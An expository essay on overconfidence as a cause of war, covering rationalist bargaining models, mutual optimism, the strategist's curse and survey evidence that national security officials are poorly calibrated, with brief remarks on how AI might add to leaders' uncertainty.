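# Overconfidence as a cause of war in the age of AI

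## War as a failed bargain, and what overconfidence means

Overconfidence is a stronger belief in one's own judgment, ability or prospects than the evidence warrants. Historians, psychologists and political scientists have long considered it a cause of war, because leaders who choose to fight often expect a quicker or easier victory than they get, and some lose wars they were sure of winning. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds a difficulty, since governments must now judge weapons and software with a short wartime record.

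Overconfidence bears on the old puzzle of why governments sometimes fight instead of settling. War kills people and destroys property, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand to the terms that ended it. That holds even for a winner whose gains exceed its losses. Two governments that agreed on the likely result of a war could divide what is in dispute accordingly and avoid the deaths and destruction.

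### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon modeled the puzzle in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), treating each state as a single decision-maker. Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 100, such as a province and its revenue. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any division that gives it more than 50 to fighting. B prefers any division that leaves it more than 30, so A must get less than 70. Both states therefore prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 to fighting.

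This set of settlements is the bargaining range. If the whole stake counts as 1, p is A's chance of winning, and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. A change in relative strength shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 80 to 100 percent of the stake. Costs are measured relative to what the stake is worth to each side, so a government that cares little about the province has high costs even if it expects few casualties.

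The result depends on three assumptions: both sides know that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently; neither likes gambling for its own sake; and they can divide the stake. Fearon doubts that the third assumption fails often, because governments can add money or concessions on other matters. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Before the Franco-Prussian War, nobody proposed that rival princes take turns on the Spanish throne, but custom and domestic politics ruled this out more than anything about the throne itself.

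### How rational leaders can still end up fighting

Fearon finds two main ways the bargain can fail even when both sides are rational. One starts with private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Suppose A is unsure how much a war would hurt B. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that fighting would cost B 30, in which case B would let A have up to 90 to avoid it. A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that fighting would cost B only 10, in which case B would fight over any demand above 70. If A demands 70, it is certain to get it. If it demands 90, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting 90 and a 40 per cent chance of a war worth 50 to A, an average of 74. A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war, even though it has made no mistake in its estimates.

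A can't rely on B to say how much a war would hurt B, because B has a motive to misrepresent it. If claiming to be unafraid of war brought a smaller demand, B would make that claim even when frightened, so A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning changed little in Berlin. Mobilising troops is more believable than talking, since a bluffer would hesitate to do it, but it also makes war more likely.

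The other way bargaining can fail is through a commitment problem. Both sides can see a deal they prefer to war, but one of them would have reason to break it later, and no authority stands above states to enforce it. A state whose power is rising fast can promise its neighbour generous terms today, but the neighbour knows that in a few years the rising state will be strong enough to demand more. The neighbour may attack while its chances are still good, because it fears the peace it would later have to accept more than it fears a later invasion. A large advantage in striking first can also make a stable deal impossible. With costs of 10 on each side, this happens once A's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when it waits for B to attack.

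### Leaders with the same facts

Unlike these two explanations, an older one depends on leaders being biased. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". When it is clear which side is stronger, the weaker one gives way. When it is in doubt, neither does, and fighting shows what diplomacy could not. There is plenty of room for error in judging relative strength. According to a Hoover Institution review of the book, Blainey's account of these estimates includes armed force and the ability to apply it in the chosen place, the likely behaviour of outside nations, unity at home, memories of the last war, prosperity, ideology and the personalities of the leaders. *The Paradoxes of War*, Geoffrey Lehmann's review of the 2025 edition, quotes the book's central finding that most nations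 "entered wars with an unjustified degree of optimism".

Fearon objects first that war does not require a disagreement about strength. In the example above, A and B agree that A would win with probability 0.6, but they may still fight because A does not know B's costs. His second objection is that such a disagreement is not a rational explanation for war unless its source is explained. Fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any difference between their estimates must come from private information. Blainey himself traced the disagreement to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact".

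That leaves the psychological alternative, in which leaders who have the same facts are each too optimistic about a war. Fearon set it aside to find out what rational states would do, not because he thought it rare. He wrote that limits on human reasoning may explain more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. If secrets were the main source, a leader who met unexpectedly stubborn resistance in a crisis should decide that the opponent was stronger than he had thought and lower his estimate of his own chances. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. His remark rests on one scholar's reading of the diplomatic record up to 1995, but he had little reason to volunteer it, because it favors a rival to his own rationalist explanation. Theorists still dispute whether optimism on both sides can cause a war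 between fully rational states.

In actual cases the two sources of disagreement are mixed. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff privately put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Part of this gap came from private information, since the Japanese knew the weaknesses of the Russian forces in the region from their intelligence and how a decade of reform had improved their own untested army. Russian contempt for the Japanese also contributed. Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, quotes a member of the Russian general staff who said that the Russians would only have to throw their caps at the Japanese to make them run.

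### Three forms of overconfidence

Psychologists used "overconfidence" for several different errors until Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished overestimation, overplacement and overprecision in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008).

Overestimation is rating one's own performance, ability or chance of success too high. A student who thinks he got five quiz questions right but got three has overestimated his score. Russian planners made this error in 2022, when they gave themselves ten days to take over Ukraine, according to captured documents described in *Ukraine war* (2022), a notice from the London defence institute RUSI.

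Overplacement is rating oneself too high relative to others, as when a student believes her score was the best in the class but half the class did better. Van Evera recounts that shortly before the Second World War, the Polish vice-minister for war declared his country "certainly" superior to Germany in military strength. Germany overran Poland in little more than a month, with Soviet forces invading from the east.

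Overprecision is being too certain that one is right. Researchers measure it by asking people for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. Fewer than half of these ranges contain the right answer. This is a failure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90 per cent ranges contain the truth nine times in ten, and the things she calls 70 per cent likely happen seven times in ten.

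Before the invasion of Iraq, the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, gave such a range. He said in a radio interview, covered in CBS News' *Rumsfeld*, that a war might last "five days or five weeks or five months", but certainly no longer. The regular Iraqi forces did collapse within weeks. Rumsfeld was also more careful in February 2003, when he called the cost of the war and the number of troops needed afterwards "unknowable", as Garamone (2003) reported in *Rumsfeld on Iraq*. But even then the longest duration he mentioned was six months, and he later said that the insurgency could last as long as 12 years, according to The Forward's *How Long Will We Be in Iraq*. People whose countries are not fighting can be overprecise too. In 2022 leading outside experts expected a quick and decisive Russian victory in Ukraine, and CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study from a Washington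 research institute, finds their certainty as remarkable as their mistake.

The three errors do not always occur together. On hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe, wrongly, that they did worse than others. On easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores but believe, wrongly, that they did better than others. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about other people's. Suppose someone expects to get five questions out of ten right, finds the quiz very hard, and scores two. She has only a rough sense of how badly she did, so her guess stays too close to five, and she might guess three. She knows even less about everyone else, so she might guess four for them. In one experiment, students who were to compete in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon gave themselves on average a 6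 per cent chance of beating a fellow student.

This makes it harder to apply laboratory findings to war, which is both a hard task and a contest. By analogy, a general might overestimate how well his army will perform and still underrate it against the enemy's. Something similar happens in peacetime, when Van Evera thinks governments more often exaggerate the opponent's power than their own. He cites the American alarms of the 1950s over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Overplacement is more likely when a war looks easy, as it did to the Russian staff in 1904. Leaders may also not be consistently overconfident. Li (2024) tested people on baseball forecasts, abstract puzzles and guessing weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was consistent across tasks, though overprecision might be.

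### Positive illusions

A second body of research concerns the content of the inflated beliefs. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, reviewed dozens of experiments and surveys and found three positive illusions. First, people hold unrealistically good opinions of themselves. Most say that favourable adjectives describe them better than they describe the average person, and they rate themselves more highly than observers do. Second, people exaggerate their control over events, and even feel they have more control over a dice game when they throw the dice themselves. Third, they expect a better future than their peers will have, with better jobs and fewer accidents. Taylor and Brown chose the word "illusion" over "error" because an error may be a brief mistake, whereas these beliefs persist and are biased in one direction.

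The illusions extend to groups. When experimenters sort strangers into groups on a trivial basis, people soon rate their own group above the others. This matters for war because leaders' boasts are usually about their side as well as themselves. The political scientist Dominic Johnson applied the idea to decisions between states in *Overconfidence and War*.

Much of the evidence came from college students, although Taylor and Brown note that studies of other people also found all three illusions. Some of it shows only that most people call themselves better than average, often at familiar things such as driving, where overplacement would be expected anyway from later work on easy and hard tasks. The comparisons with observers and the games of chance do not have this weakness. Taylor and Brown also claimed that the illusions are good for mental health. The psychologists Colvin and Block criticized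 that claim, and Taylor and Brown (1994) replied in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*. The argument about war requires only that the illusions exist.

### Risk, bluff and bad luck

A leader can start a disastrous war without being overconfident if he is willing to take risks. If he correctly puts his chance of victory at 30 per cent and attacks anyway, he does so because he is willing to gamble, not because he misjudges his chances. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, though Hitler may have been one. Young people's risky choices are similarly ambiguous. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* points out that these choices may reflect tolerance of risk rather than an inflated view of their chances.

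Governments can bluff by stating more confidence than they have, so public boasts are weak evidence of what they believe. Private estimates, like the one the Japanese chief of staff gave at the imperial council, are much better evidence. Some boasting is sincere, however. In the research that Taylor and Brown reviewed, people rated themselves at least as favourably in private as in public, and they acted on those ratings.

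Bad luck is the hardest to separate from overconfidence. A government with a true 80 per cent chance of winning will lose one war in five, so losing does not by itself show that it misjudged its chances. Showing overconfidence requires either evidence available at the time that should have lowered the estimate, or a long run of forecasts to compare with results. When both sides are confident of winning the same war, at least one must be overestimating its chances, because the two chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. Van Evera, who surveyed thirty wars, reports at least some false optimism about relative power before every major war since 1740. But a list of wars leaves out the crises that ended peacefully, and he says he did not systematically measure optimism in peacetime.

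### AI-era crises

An AI-era crisis is a confrontation between states in which AI is part of the military balance, the advice leaders receive, or what is in dispute. In such a crisis, AI might increase overconfidence in three ways. First, nobody has tested AI as a weapon in a war between well-matched powers, and Fearon noted that analysts with the same information about a military technology may still disagree about its effect on a battle because the problem is too complex for them. Second, governments learn much of what they know about AI from the companies that build it, and those companies have reasons to expect a great deal of it. Third, a leader or staff officer may ask a model how a war would go and come away with a firmer belief than the evidence supports.

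## How inflated estimates remove the room for a settlement

The bargaining range in the dispute over the province ran from 50 to 70 because both governments knew that A had a 60 per cent chance of winning and that a war would cost each of them 10. Now suppose each government overrates its own chance, A by b<sub>A</sub> and B by b<sub>B</sub>. A refuses any share below p + b<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>A</sub>, and B refuses to let A have more than p − b<sub>B</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. The range shrinks from both ends, to a width of c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub> − b<sub>A</sub> − b<sub>B</sub>. A settlement is possible only if the sum of the two errors does not exceed the sum of the costs the two sides expect.

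| What the two sides believe | A insists on at least | B lets A have at most | Room for a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge correctly and expect costs of 10 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Each overrates its chance by 5 points | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| Each overrates its chance by 15 points | 65 | 55 | None |
| A alone overrates its chance by 25 points | 75 | 70 | None |
| Both judge their chances correctly but expect costs of 2 | 58 | 62 | 4 |
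| Both expect costs of 2 and overrate their chances by 5 points | 63 | 57 | None |

An error of 5 points on each side does not prevent a deal. A puts its chance of winning at 65 per cent and B puts its own at 45, which adds up to 110 per cent, so they cannot both be right. This is mutual optimism, even though B thinks it would probably lose. But a settlement would save the two sides 20 points of cost, more than their combined error of 10 points.

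With errors of 15 points, A wants at least 65 and B wants to keep at least 45, but the province is worth only 100. A is content with the current division only if it already holds 65 or more, and B only if A holds 55 or less, so whatever the division is, at least one of them would rather fight than live with it.

A large error on one side is enough to prevent a settlement. If A overrates itself by 25 points and B sees the balance correctly, B would give up as much as 70, but A holds out for at least 75, even though a war is really worth only 50 to it. Whether a settlement is possible depends on the sum of the two sides' errors, so B can offset A's overconfidence by underrating itself. If A makes the same error but B underrates itself by 10 points, B will give up as much as 80, and the two can settle anywhere between 75 and 80. A then gets more than a war was really worth to it, and its leaders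 have no reason to suspect that they misjudged their strength.

### Wars that look cheap

Expecting low costs from a war narrows the range of possible settlements but does not remove it by itself. If both sides judge their chances correctly but expect costs of 2 instead of 10, they can still agree on anything between 58 and 62, because each expects to lose something by fighting. The narrower range leaves much less margin for error. If each side's estimate is off by 5 points, which was harmless when both expected costs of 10, A now insists on at least 63 and B refuses to go above 57.

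A settlement is therefore possible only if the two sides' total overestimate is no larger than their total expected cost, measured as a share of the stake. That limit was 20 points in the original example and is 4 points when each side expects costs of 2. If the expected costs add up to more than the stake itself, a range of acceptable settlements exists however overconfident the two sides are about victory. Two governments that were both certain of winning could still agree to split the province. An all-out nuclear war would meet that condition for almost any stake. A limited strike might not, if its planners expected no retaliation.

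Leaders are likely to make both errors together. Someone who overrates his army will usually expect it to win sooner, and a shorter war costs less. If A's leader is 5 points too sure of winning and also expects costs of 2 when the true figure is 10, he insists on 63 when he should accept anything above 50. The Strategy Bridge's *The Fallacy of the Short, Sharp War* cites Germany in 1914, Japan in 1941 and the United States in 2003 as powers that started wars on optimistic assumptions. Because costs are measured relative to the stake, the costs of even a bloody war can seem small to a government that believes its survival is in question.

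### What the enemy's readiness to fight should reveal

If A believes it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, it ought to wonder why B doesn't back down. B has its own intelligence and knows its own army, so its readiness to fight might mean that A has missed something. The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that rational leaders would draw this inference, and that it would stop them from fighting.

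A dice game illustrates this. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, a tie pays nothing, and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, neither wins or pays anything. If Alice rolls a 4, she would beat a random roll three times in six and lose to it twice, so playing looks worthwhile if the fee is below one-sixth.

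But Bob can decline too, and he would do so with a 1, 2 or 3. If he agrees to play, he must have at least a 4, so Alice's 4 can only tie or lose. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should Bob. Each now knows that the other plays only with a 5 or a 6, so they should decline with a 5 as well. A player with a 6 can then expect only a tie and a fee, so nobody plays, whatever they roll.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general result that war cannot occur in equilibrium under certain assumptions. They assume a common prior, the formal name for Fearon's premise that rational leaders with the same information reach the same estimate. They also assume that war breaks out only if both sides stand firm, and that either side can choose a settlement instead, on terms that are the same whichever side chooses it. Finally, they assume that both sides know war is wasteful and know when it is about to start.

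The proof averages over all the situations in which the two states would fight. On average across them, each state must expect at least as much from fighting, after its costs, as from settling. But the two states' average chances of winning add up to 100 per cent, and so do their average shares under a settlement. After subtracting the costs of war, at least one state must do worse by fighting than by settling. Fey and Ramsay explain the intuition with a telephone hot line: if both sides knew that they were about to fight, at least one would want to call with an offer that the other would accept.

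This requires leaders to work out what an opponent's decision implies about its information. In the dice game, players who skip that step go ahead whenever both roll 4 or more, which happens a quarter of the time. On average they gain nothing and lose the fee. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) draws on a long line of economics research on this kind of mistake, in which people correctly judge how often others act in a certain way and how often others are strong or weak, but fail to connect the two.

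The article applies the mistake to a war over resources. Suppose each of two countries is equally likely to have 100 units or none. The winner of a war takes everything, less a cost of 5, and the loser gets nothing. A rich country beats a poor one 90 per cent of the time and another rich one half the time. The leader of a rich country might reason that his average chance of winning is 70 per cent and the average prize is 145, so war is worth 101.5, slightly more than the 100 he already has. But the larger prize comes only from a rich enemy, which is harder to beat, so he expects too much from war even though he doesn't overrate his army. If he matched each prize with the chance of winning it, he would find that war is worth 91.5, and he would keep the peace.

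### Leaders who ignore bad news or start from different beliefs

Fey and Ramsay also prove their result for leaders who reason imperfectly because they are inattentive or avoid unpleasant information. Suppose that an intelligence service tells a leader when an enemy's ally has stayed neutral, but reports nothing when the ally has joined the enemy. A careful leader would infer from the silence that the ally has joined, while a careless one would go on thinking that both were possible. Even if both leaders are careless in this way, no equilibrium contains a war.

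A leader who misses bad news estimates his chance of winning as an average over good and bad cases. War breaks out in the bad cases only if he wants to fight even on that average estimate. If both leaders do, their average estimates still add up to 100 per cent, so the costs of the war leave at least one of them worse off than a settlement would.

The result depends on two conditions. First, a leader must never rule out the true situation. Second, for any two situations, the sets of possibilities he has not ruled out must either have nothing in common or one must contain the other. Fey and Ramsay show that if either condition fails, leaders who reason rationally from their flawed beliefs can both choose to fight. The first condition is necessary because a leader who is certain to lose may attack if he has ruled out losing.

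An example makes the other condition clearer. Suppose A's missiles are faulty, or its army is short of fuel, or neither is true. The probabilities are 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7, and A would lose a war in the first two cases and win in the third. When the missiles are faulty, A's leader considers that they might be but forgets about fuel. When fuel is short, he considers that it might be but forgets about the missiles. He never rules out the truth, but in both cases he compares only one of the two problems with the possibility that all is well, so he puts his chance of winning at 60 per cent. When all is well, he knows that he will win. B knows only the probabilities, and correctly puts its own chance at 57 per cent. The two estimates therefore always add up to at least 117 per cent, and both sides may prefer to fight if the costs of war are low enough.

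Leaders who process information correctly can also disagree if they start from different beliefs, or priors. Two staffs with the same reports may disagree about whether morale or firepower wins battles. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam explored such a model in 2004 and found that it could produce war. Fey and Ramsay showed that any game between leaders who share a prior but process information badly can be rewritten as a game between fully rational leaders with different priors, and vice versa. They prefer the version with flawed processing because the other assumes the disagreement without explaining its source.

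The research on positive illusions offers one explanation. A commander who thinks his troops are better than any evidence would support would still think so after reading every report. The b<sub>A</sub> and b<sub>B</sub> in the worked cases describe beliefs of this kind. Fey and Ramsay's theorem is therefore compatible with an account of war based on strong bias, but it counts against a weaker version in which leaders go to war merely because they overlook bad news, at least where both sides must choose to fight.

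Fey and Ramsay recommended looking for causes of war other than optimism. They questioned whether optimism led Germany into the First World War. Its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had written that a conflict with Russia was coming within a year or two, and that Germany had to fight while it could still come out fairly well. His reasoning points to a commitment problem instead.

### The reply: peace also needs two

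In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar objected that Fey and Ramsay had ruled out war by giving each side the power to impose peace. Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose 25 in the fighting whoever won, so war is worth 25 to each. The settlement on offer gives one state 80 and the other 20. The state with 20 would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model it cannot, because its opponent can impose the settlement by choosing to negotiate. Both states have complete information, so the absence of war does not result from what they infer about each other.

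Slantchev and Tarar also modeled the hot line, letting the state that is satisfied with the present division answer any refusal with another offer. War starts only if that state lets a refusal stand. In every equilibrium, the present division lasts forever. The satisfied state never has to concede anything, and its opponent gets less than it could expect from fighting. They argue that in practice the opponent would attack.

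In their own account, mutual optimism leads to war through the gamble that Fearon described, except that A is now unsure of B's strength rather than B's costs. Suppose A must make B one offer over a prize worth 100, and B is either strong, with a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 40 per cent chance. A war costs each side 10. If A offers 50, B accepts either way and A keeps 50. If A offers 30, a weak B accepts and A keeps 70, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected 30. The low offer gives A a higher expected payoff if A thinks B is less than 50 per cent likely to be strong. War breaks out only if A is optimistic enough to make the low offer and B is strong enough to refuse it.

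By the same formula, if each side expects costs of 2, A makes the low offer unless it thinks B is at least 83 per cent likely to be strong. Low expected costs are therefore worrying even apart from any effect on the margin for error, because they encourage rational leaders to gamble on a low offer.

Bias can also affect this gamble. Suppose B is 60 per cent likely to be strong, but A overrates its own prospects and puts the figure at 40 per cent. A makes the low offer because it believes the offer is worth 54, more than the 50 it could have had for certain. The offer is really worth 46. If B turns out to be strong, the two go to war, although B would have let A have 50 and A, even at its inflated estimate, would have preferred anything above 42 to fighting. An overestimate can therefore cause a war even when it is much too small to remove the bargaining range.

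Slantchev and Tarar address the objection that B's refusal reveals its strength, so A should then want to improve its offer. They answer that this works only when B has just two possible levels of strength. If B's chance of winning might be 25, 50 or 75 per cent, a first refusal rules out only 25 per cent. A may still hope that the chance is 50 per cent, and make a second offer that B will refuse if it is 75 per cent.

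They also explain why a show of readiness carries less information in a crisis than in the dice game. Bob has no reason to agree to play with a bad roll, so his agreement shows that he has a good one. A weak state has a reason to bluff, so A cannot be as sure that B's readiness to fight shows strength. If B takes a real risk of war to make its threat believable, its attempt to correct A's optimism may start the war.

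The argument so far assumes rational leaders. Slantchev and Tarar remark that the puzzle is much easier to solve if leaders can be irrational. If a leader is sure that his side is superior and thinks the enemy leader cannot see it, "nothing she does would alter his conviction". He takes her willingness to fight as a sign that she is foolish, and may even want a war to teach her a lesson. If she thinks the same of him, neither learns anything from the other's resolve.

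An enemy's readiness to fight can correct a state's inflated estimate of its chances only if the state already believes the enemy could be right. If it thinks the enemy is bluffing or has misjudged the balance of power, it won't treat the enemy's firmness as evidence about strength.

### Wars that one side can start alone

Fey and Ramsay returned to the question in a draft of *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), which considers wars that either side can start. They described their earlier model as a thought experiment, not a realistic picture of conflict. They also criticised Slantchev and Tarar's reply, in which the main model gives only one state private information. That state counts as optimistic if it is likely to do well in a war, but the other counts as optimistic if it expects its low offer to succeed. Fey and Ramsay wanted the same test for both. Where the two sides can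 bargain over terms, they proposed using the term "mutual optimism" only when the bargaining range is empty. By that standard, the war that follows A's low offer in the example above is not a case of mutual optimism, because a bargaining range still existed.

This dispute is partly about definitions. Under the broader definition used here, two estimates that add up to 110 per cent already count as mutual optimism, whether or not they prevent a deal. But some of the later results do not depend on what counts as mutual optimism. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) studied games in which either of two states can reject a peaceful settlement by attacking. They call a state optimistic if, going only by its own information, it expects more from war than from the settlement. If either state might be optimistic, every equilibrium in which neither side randomises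 its choice carries some risk of war. If neither state is ever optimistic, a peaceful equilibrium exists. Whenever war can happen between two optimists, it can also happen when at least one side is not optimistic.

Their main example involves a new and unproven weapon, such as poison gas or the tank in the First World War. Each state is equally likely to be able to attack with the weapon, to have only a defence against it, or to have neither, and its opponent does not know which. The settlement gives each side 50, and a war reduces each side's payoff by less than 7. A state that can attack with the weapon beats a state with neither 90 per cent of the time, but beats a state with only the defence 30 per cent of the time. In all other pairings, each side is equally likely to win.

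A state that can attack with the weapon has a 57 per cent chance of winning, averaged over the three possible opponents, and so does a state that can only defend against it. Both are optimistic, while an unprotected state, with a 37 per cent chance, is not. In equilibrium, only the states that can attack with the weapon start wars. When one of them meets an unprotected state, they fight although only one side is optimistic. Two states that can only defend against the weapon remain at peace although both are optimistic.

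A state's decision whether to attack matters only if the other state would not attack, so it should consider only that case. If the state has a defence, its defence gives it no advantage in that case. Its chance of winning falls to 50 per cent and war is no longer worth fighting, so the defended states hold back.

The same inference can also push states into war. In another example, two of the three kinds of state have a 65 per cent chance against the third, and all other pairings are even. With costs between 5 and 15, no state is optimistic, and one equilibrium is peaceful. But in another, both stronger kinds attack, and war breaks out in eight of the nine pairings. Each stronger state expects opponents of either stronger kind to attack whatever it does, so its choice matters only against the weak kind, which it would beat 65 per cent of the time.

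In an earlier draft, Fey and Ramsay compared this to offices shared by pairs of students. An observer who finds the light on in offices where both students are present might think that it takes two people to turn it on. A lit office with only one student in it would disprove this. Similarly, historians who find optimism on both sides before a war have not shown that the war needed both sides to be optimistic.

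This result mostly supports the view that overconfidence causes war. A single government that overestimates its chances can attack an opponent whose judgment is sound, as in the case where A alone overrated itself by 25 points. But the result also means that confident statements from both governments are weak evidence of what caused a war. One side's confidence may have made no difference, and some wars may have involved no overconfidence at all.

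### What changes when the error is a bias

If secrets caused the disagreement, sharing them would end it. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 75 per cent because it has a weapon B does not know about, and B puts its own chance at 55 per cent because it has fortifications A does not know about. Inspectors who showed each side the other's secret could bring both to the true figure of 60 per cent for A, and the range of possible settlements from 50 to 70 would reopen. The difficulty would be getting each side to reveal a secret it may want to use as a surprise in battle.

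If both sides have the same facts and each overrates itself by 15 points, the inspectors make no difference. A still insists on 65 and B still refuses to concede more than 55. Disclosure may even strengthen a biased leader's belief if he sees the other side's preparations and finds them unimpressive.

Most real disagreements probably involve both secrets and bias. Suppose the two sides' estimates add up to 130 per cent, with 12 points of the excess due to secrets and 18 to bias. Sharing the secrets would leave an excess of 18 points, just below the combined costs of 20, so a narrow range of possible settlements would reappear. If the costs were only 2 points on each side, the remaining excess would still rule out a settlement. Openness can therefore prevent a war between biased governments, but whether it does depends on how much bias remains and how costly the two sides expect the war to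 be.

### The strategist's curse

Leaders can also expect too much from a war even when the people who made the estimates were unbiased. Before a government attacks, its staff usually compares several plans and picks the one that looks best. Every estimate contains some error, and overestimating a plan's prospects makes the staff more likely to pick it. The chosen plan is therefore likely to be one whose prospects they overestimated. The political scientist Dan Altman named this the strategist's curse in 2015.

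Suppose a staff considers ten plans, each with a true 40 per cent chance of success. Its estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each is as likely to be too low as too high. The average of the ten estimates is about right, but the highest is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the truth. The best-looking plan therefore appears to have about a 40 + 1.54 × 15 = 63 per cent chance of success. The leader hears a figure that is 23 points too high, even though nobody on the staff has been boastful or careless.

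The same thing happens wherever people choose by comparing estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased.

The error grows with the number of plans the staff compares and with its uncertainty about each. With three plans instead of ten, the best would appear to have a 53 per cent chance. With a hundred, which an AI tool might generate, the figure would be about 78 per cent. If the staff could judge each plan to within 5 points instead of 15, the best of ten would appear to have a 48 per cent chance. New weapons and unfamiliar enemies make estimates less reliable, so they should increase the error.

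The calculation exaggerates the problem by treating all ten plans as equally good, when real plans differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their article replaced faulty figures but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Suppose the plans' true chances of success vary around 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points, the same as that of the errors in judging them. The best-looking plan would then appear to have about a 73 per cent chance but would really have about 56 per cent. The leader would have found a better plan than average but would still overrate it by about 16 points. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If all ten plans rest on the same mistaken belief about the enemy's morale, choosing among them neither causes nor removes that error.

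An overestimate of this size can be enough to prevent a settlement. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 40 per cent, its chosen plan appears to give it 63 per cent, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the stakes by fighting. A insists on at least 53 per cent of the stakes, but B, which correctly judges its own chance to be 60 per cent, will let A have no more than 50. Replacing an optimistic general with a sober one would not help, because the sober general would also choose the plan that looked best to him. B's readiness to fight may not lead A to lower its estimate either, because A is keeping its plan secret and its leaders can assume that B is confident only because it hasn't seen the plan.

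## Measured overconfidence among officials, negotiators and players of war games

Bad luck and secret information can both look like overconfidence, so researchers test for it in two ways that rule out both. One is to give people the same information, assign them at random to opposite sides of a dispute, and ask each of them how it will end. Neither side then has secret information, and no one has chosen a side because it looked stronger. Spamann (2020) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that an event has only one true probability, so if the two sides' predictions differ systematically, at least one side must be wrong.

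The other way to measure overconfidence is to collect thousands of probability judgments and count how often they were right, because luck alone would not cause most of the errors to be in the same direction.

### Too certain about the world

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners and counted the errors in their 63,130 judgments. The officials were attending the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College, where officers typically study around the time they become colonels. Seventy-three per cent were serving in the armed forces, and the rest came from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other civilian offices. The colleges made the survey part of their courses, so more than 90 per cent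 of most classes took part.

In each survey, officials estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, answering 0 or 100, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen classes that Friedman surveyed between 2015 and 2023 were overconfident, and soldiers and civilians did about equally badly.

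Friedman compared the officials with two other groups. One was the thousands of people recruited to forecast world events for the Good Judgment Project, a study lasting several years. The other was 775 people recruited online, who took the same survey as one class at the National War College.

| Chance people gave a statement | True when officials said it | True when Good Judgment forecasters said it | True when online recruits said it |
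|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 55 per cent | 75 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 62 per cent | 85 per cent | 55 per cent |

The Good Judgment forecasters answered different questions and could look things up first, so their better results do not show that they had better instincts. The online recruits are a fairer comparison, and Friedman found that the officials were about as overconfident as the recruits.

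He also gave each official a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Giving 90 per cent to a true statement scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and giving 90 per cent to a false one scores 0.81. An answer of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. Squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily. If 57 out of 100 statements rated at 90 per cent are true, the average score is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354. Rating all of them at 57 per cent would have lowered it to 0.245.

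The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 per cent of them scored worse than 0.25, the score they would have got by answering "50 per cent" every time. About one in six did worse than they could have expected to do by picking probabilities at random. The officials did have some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But their excess certainty worsened their scores about as much as their knowledge improved them. Ninety-six per cent would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

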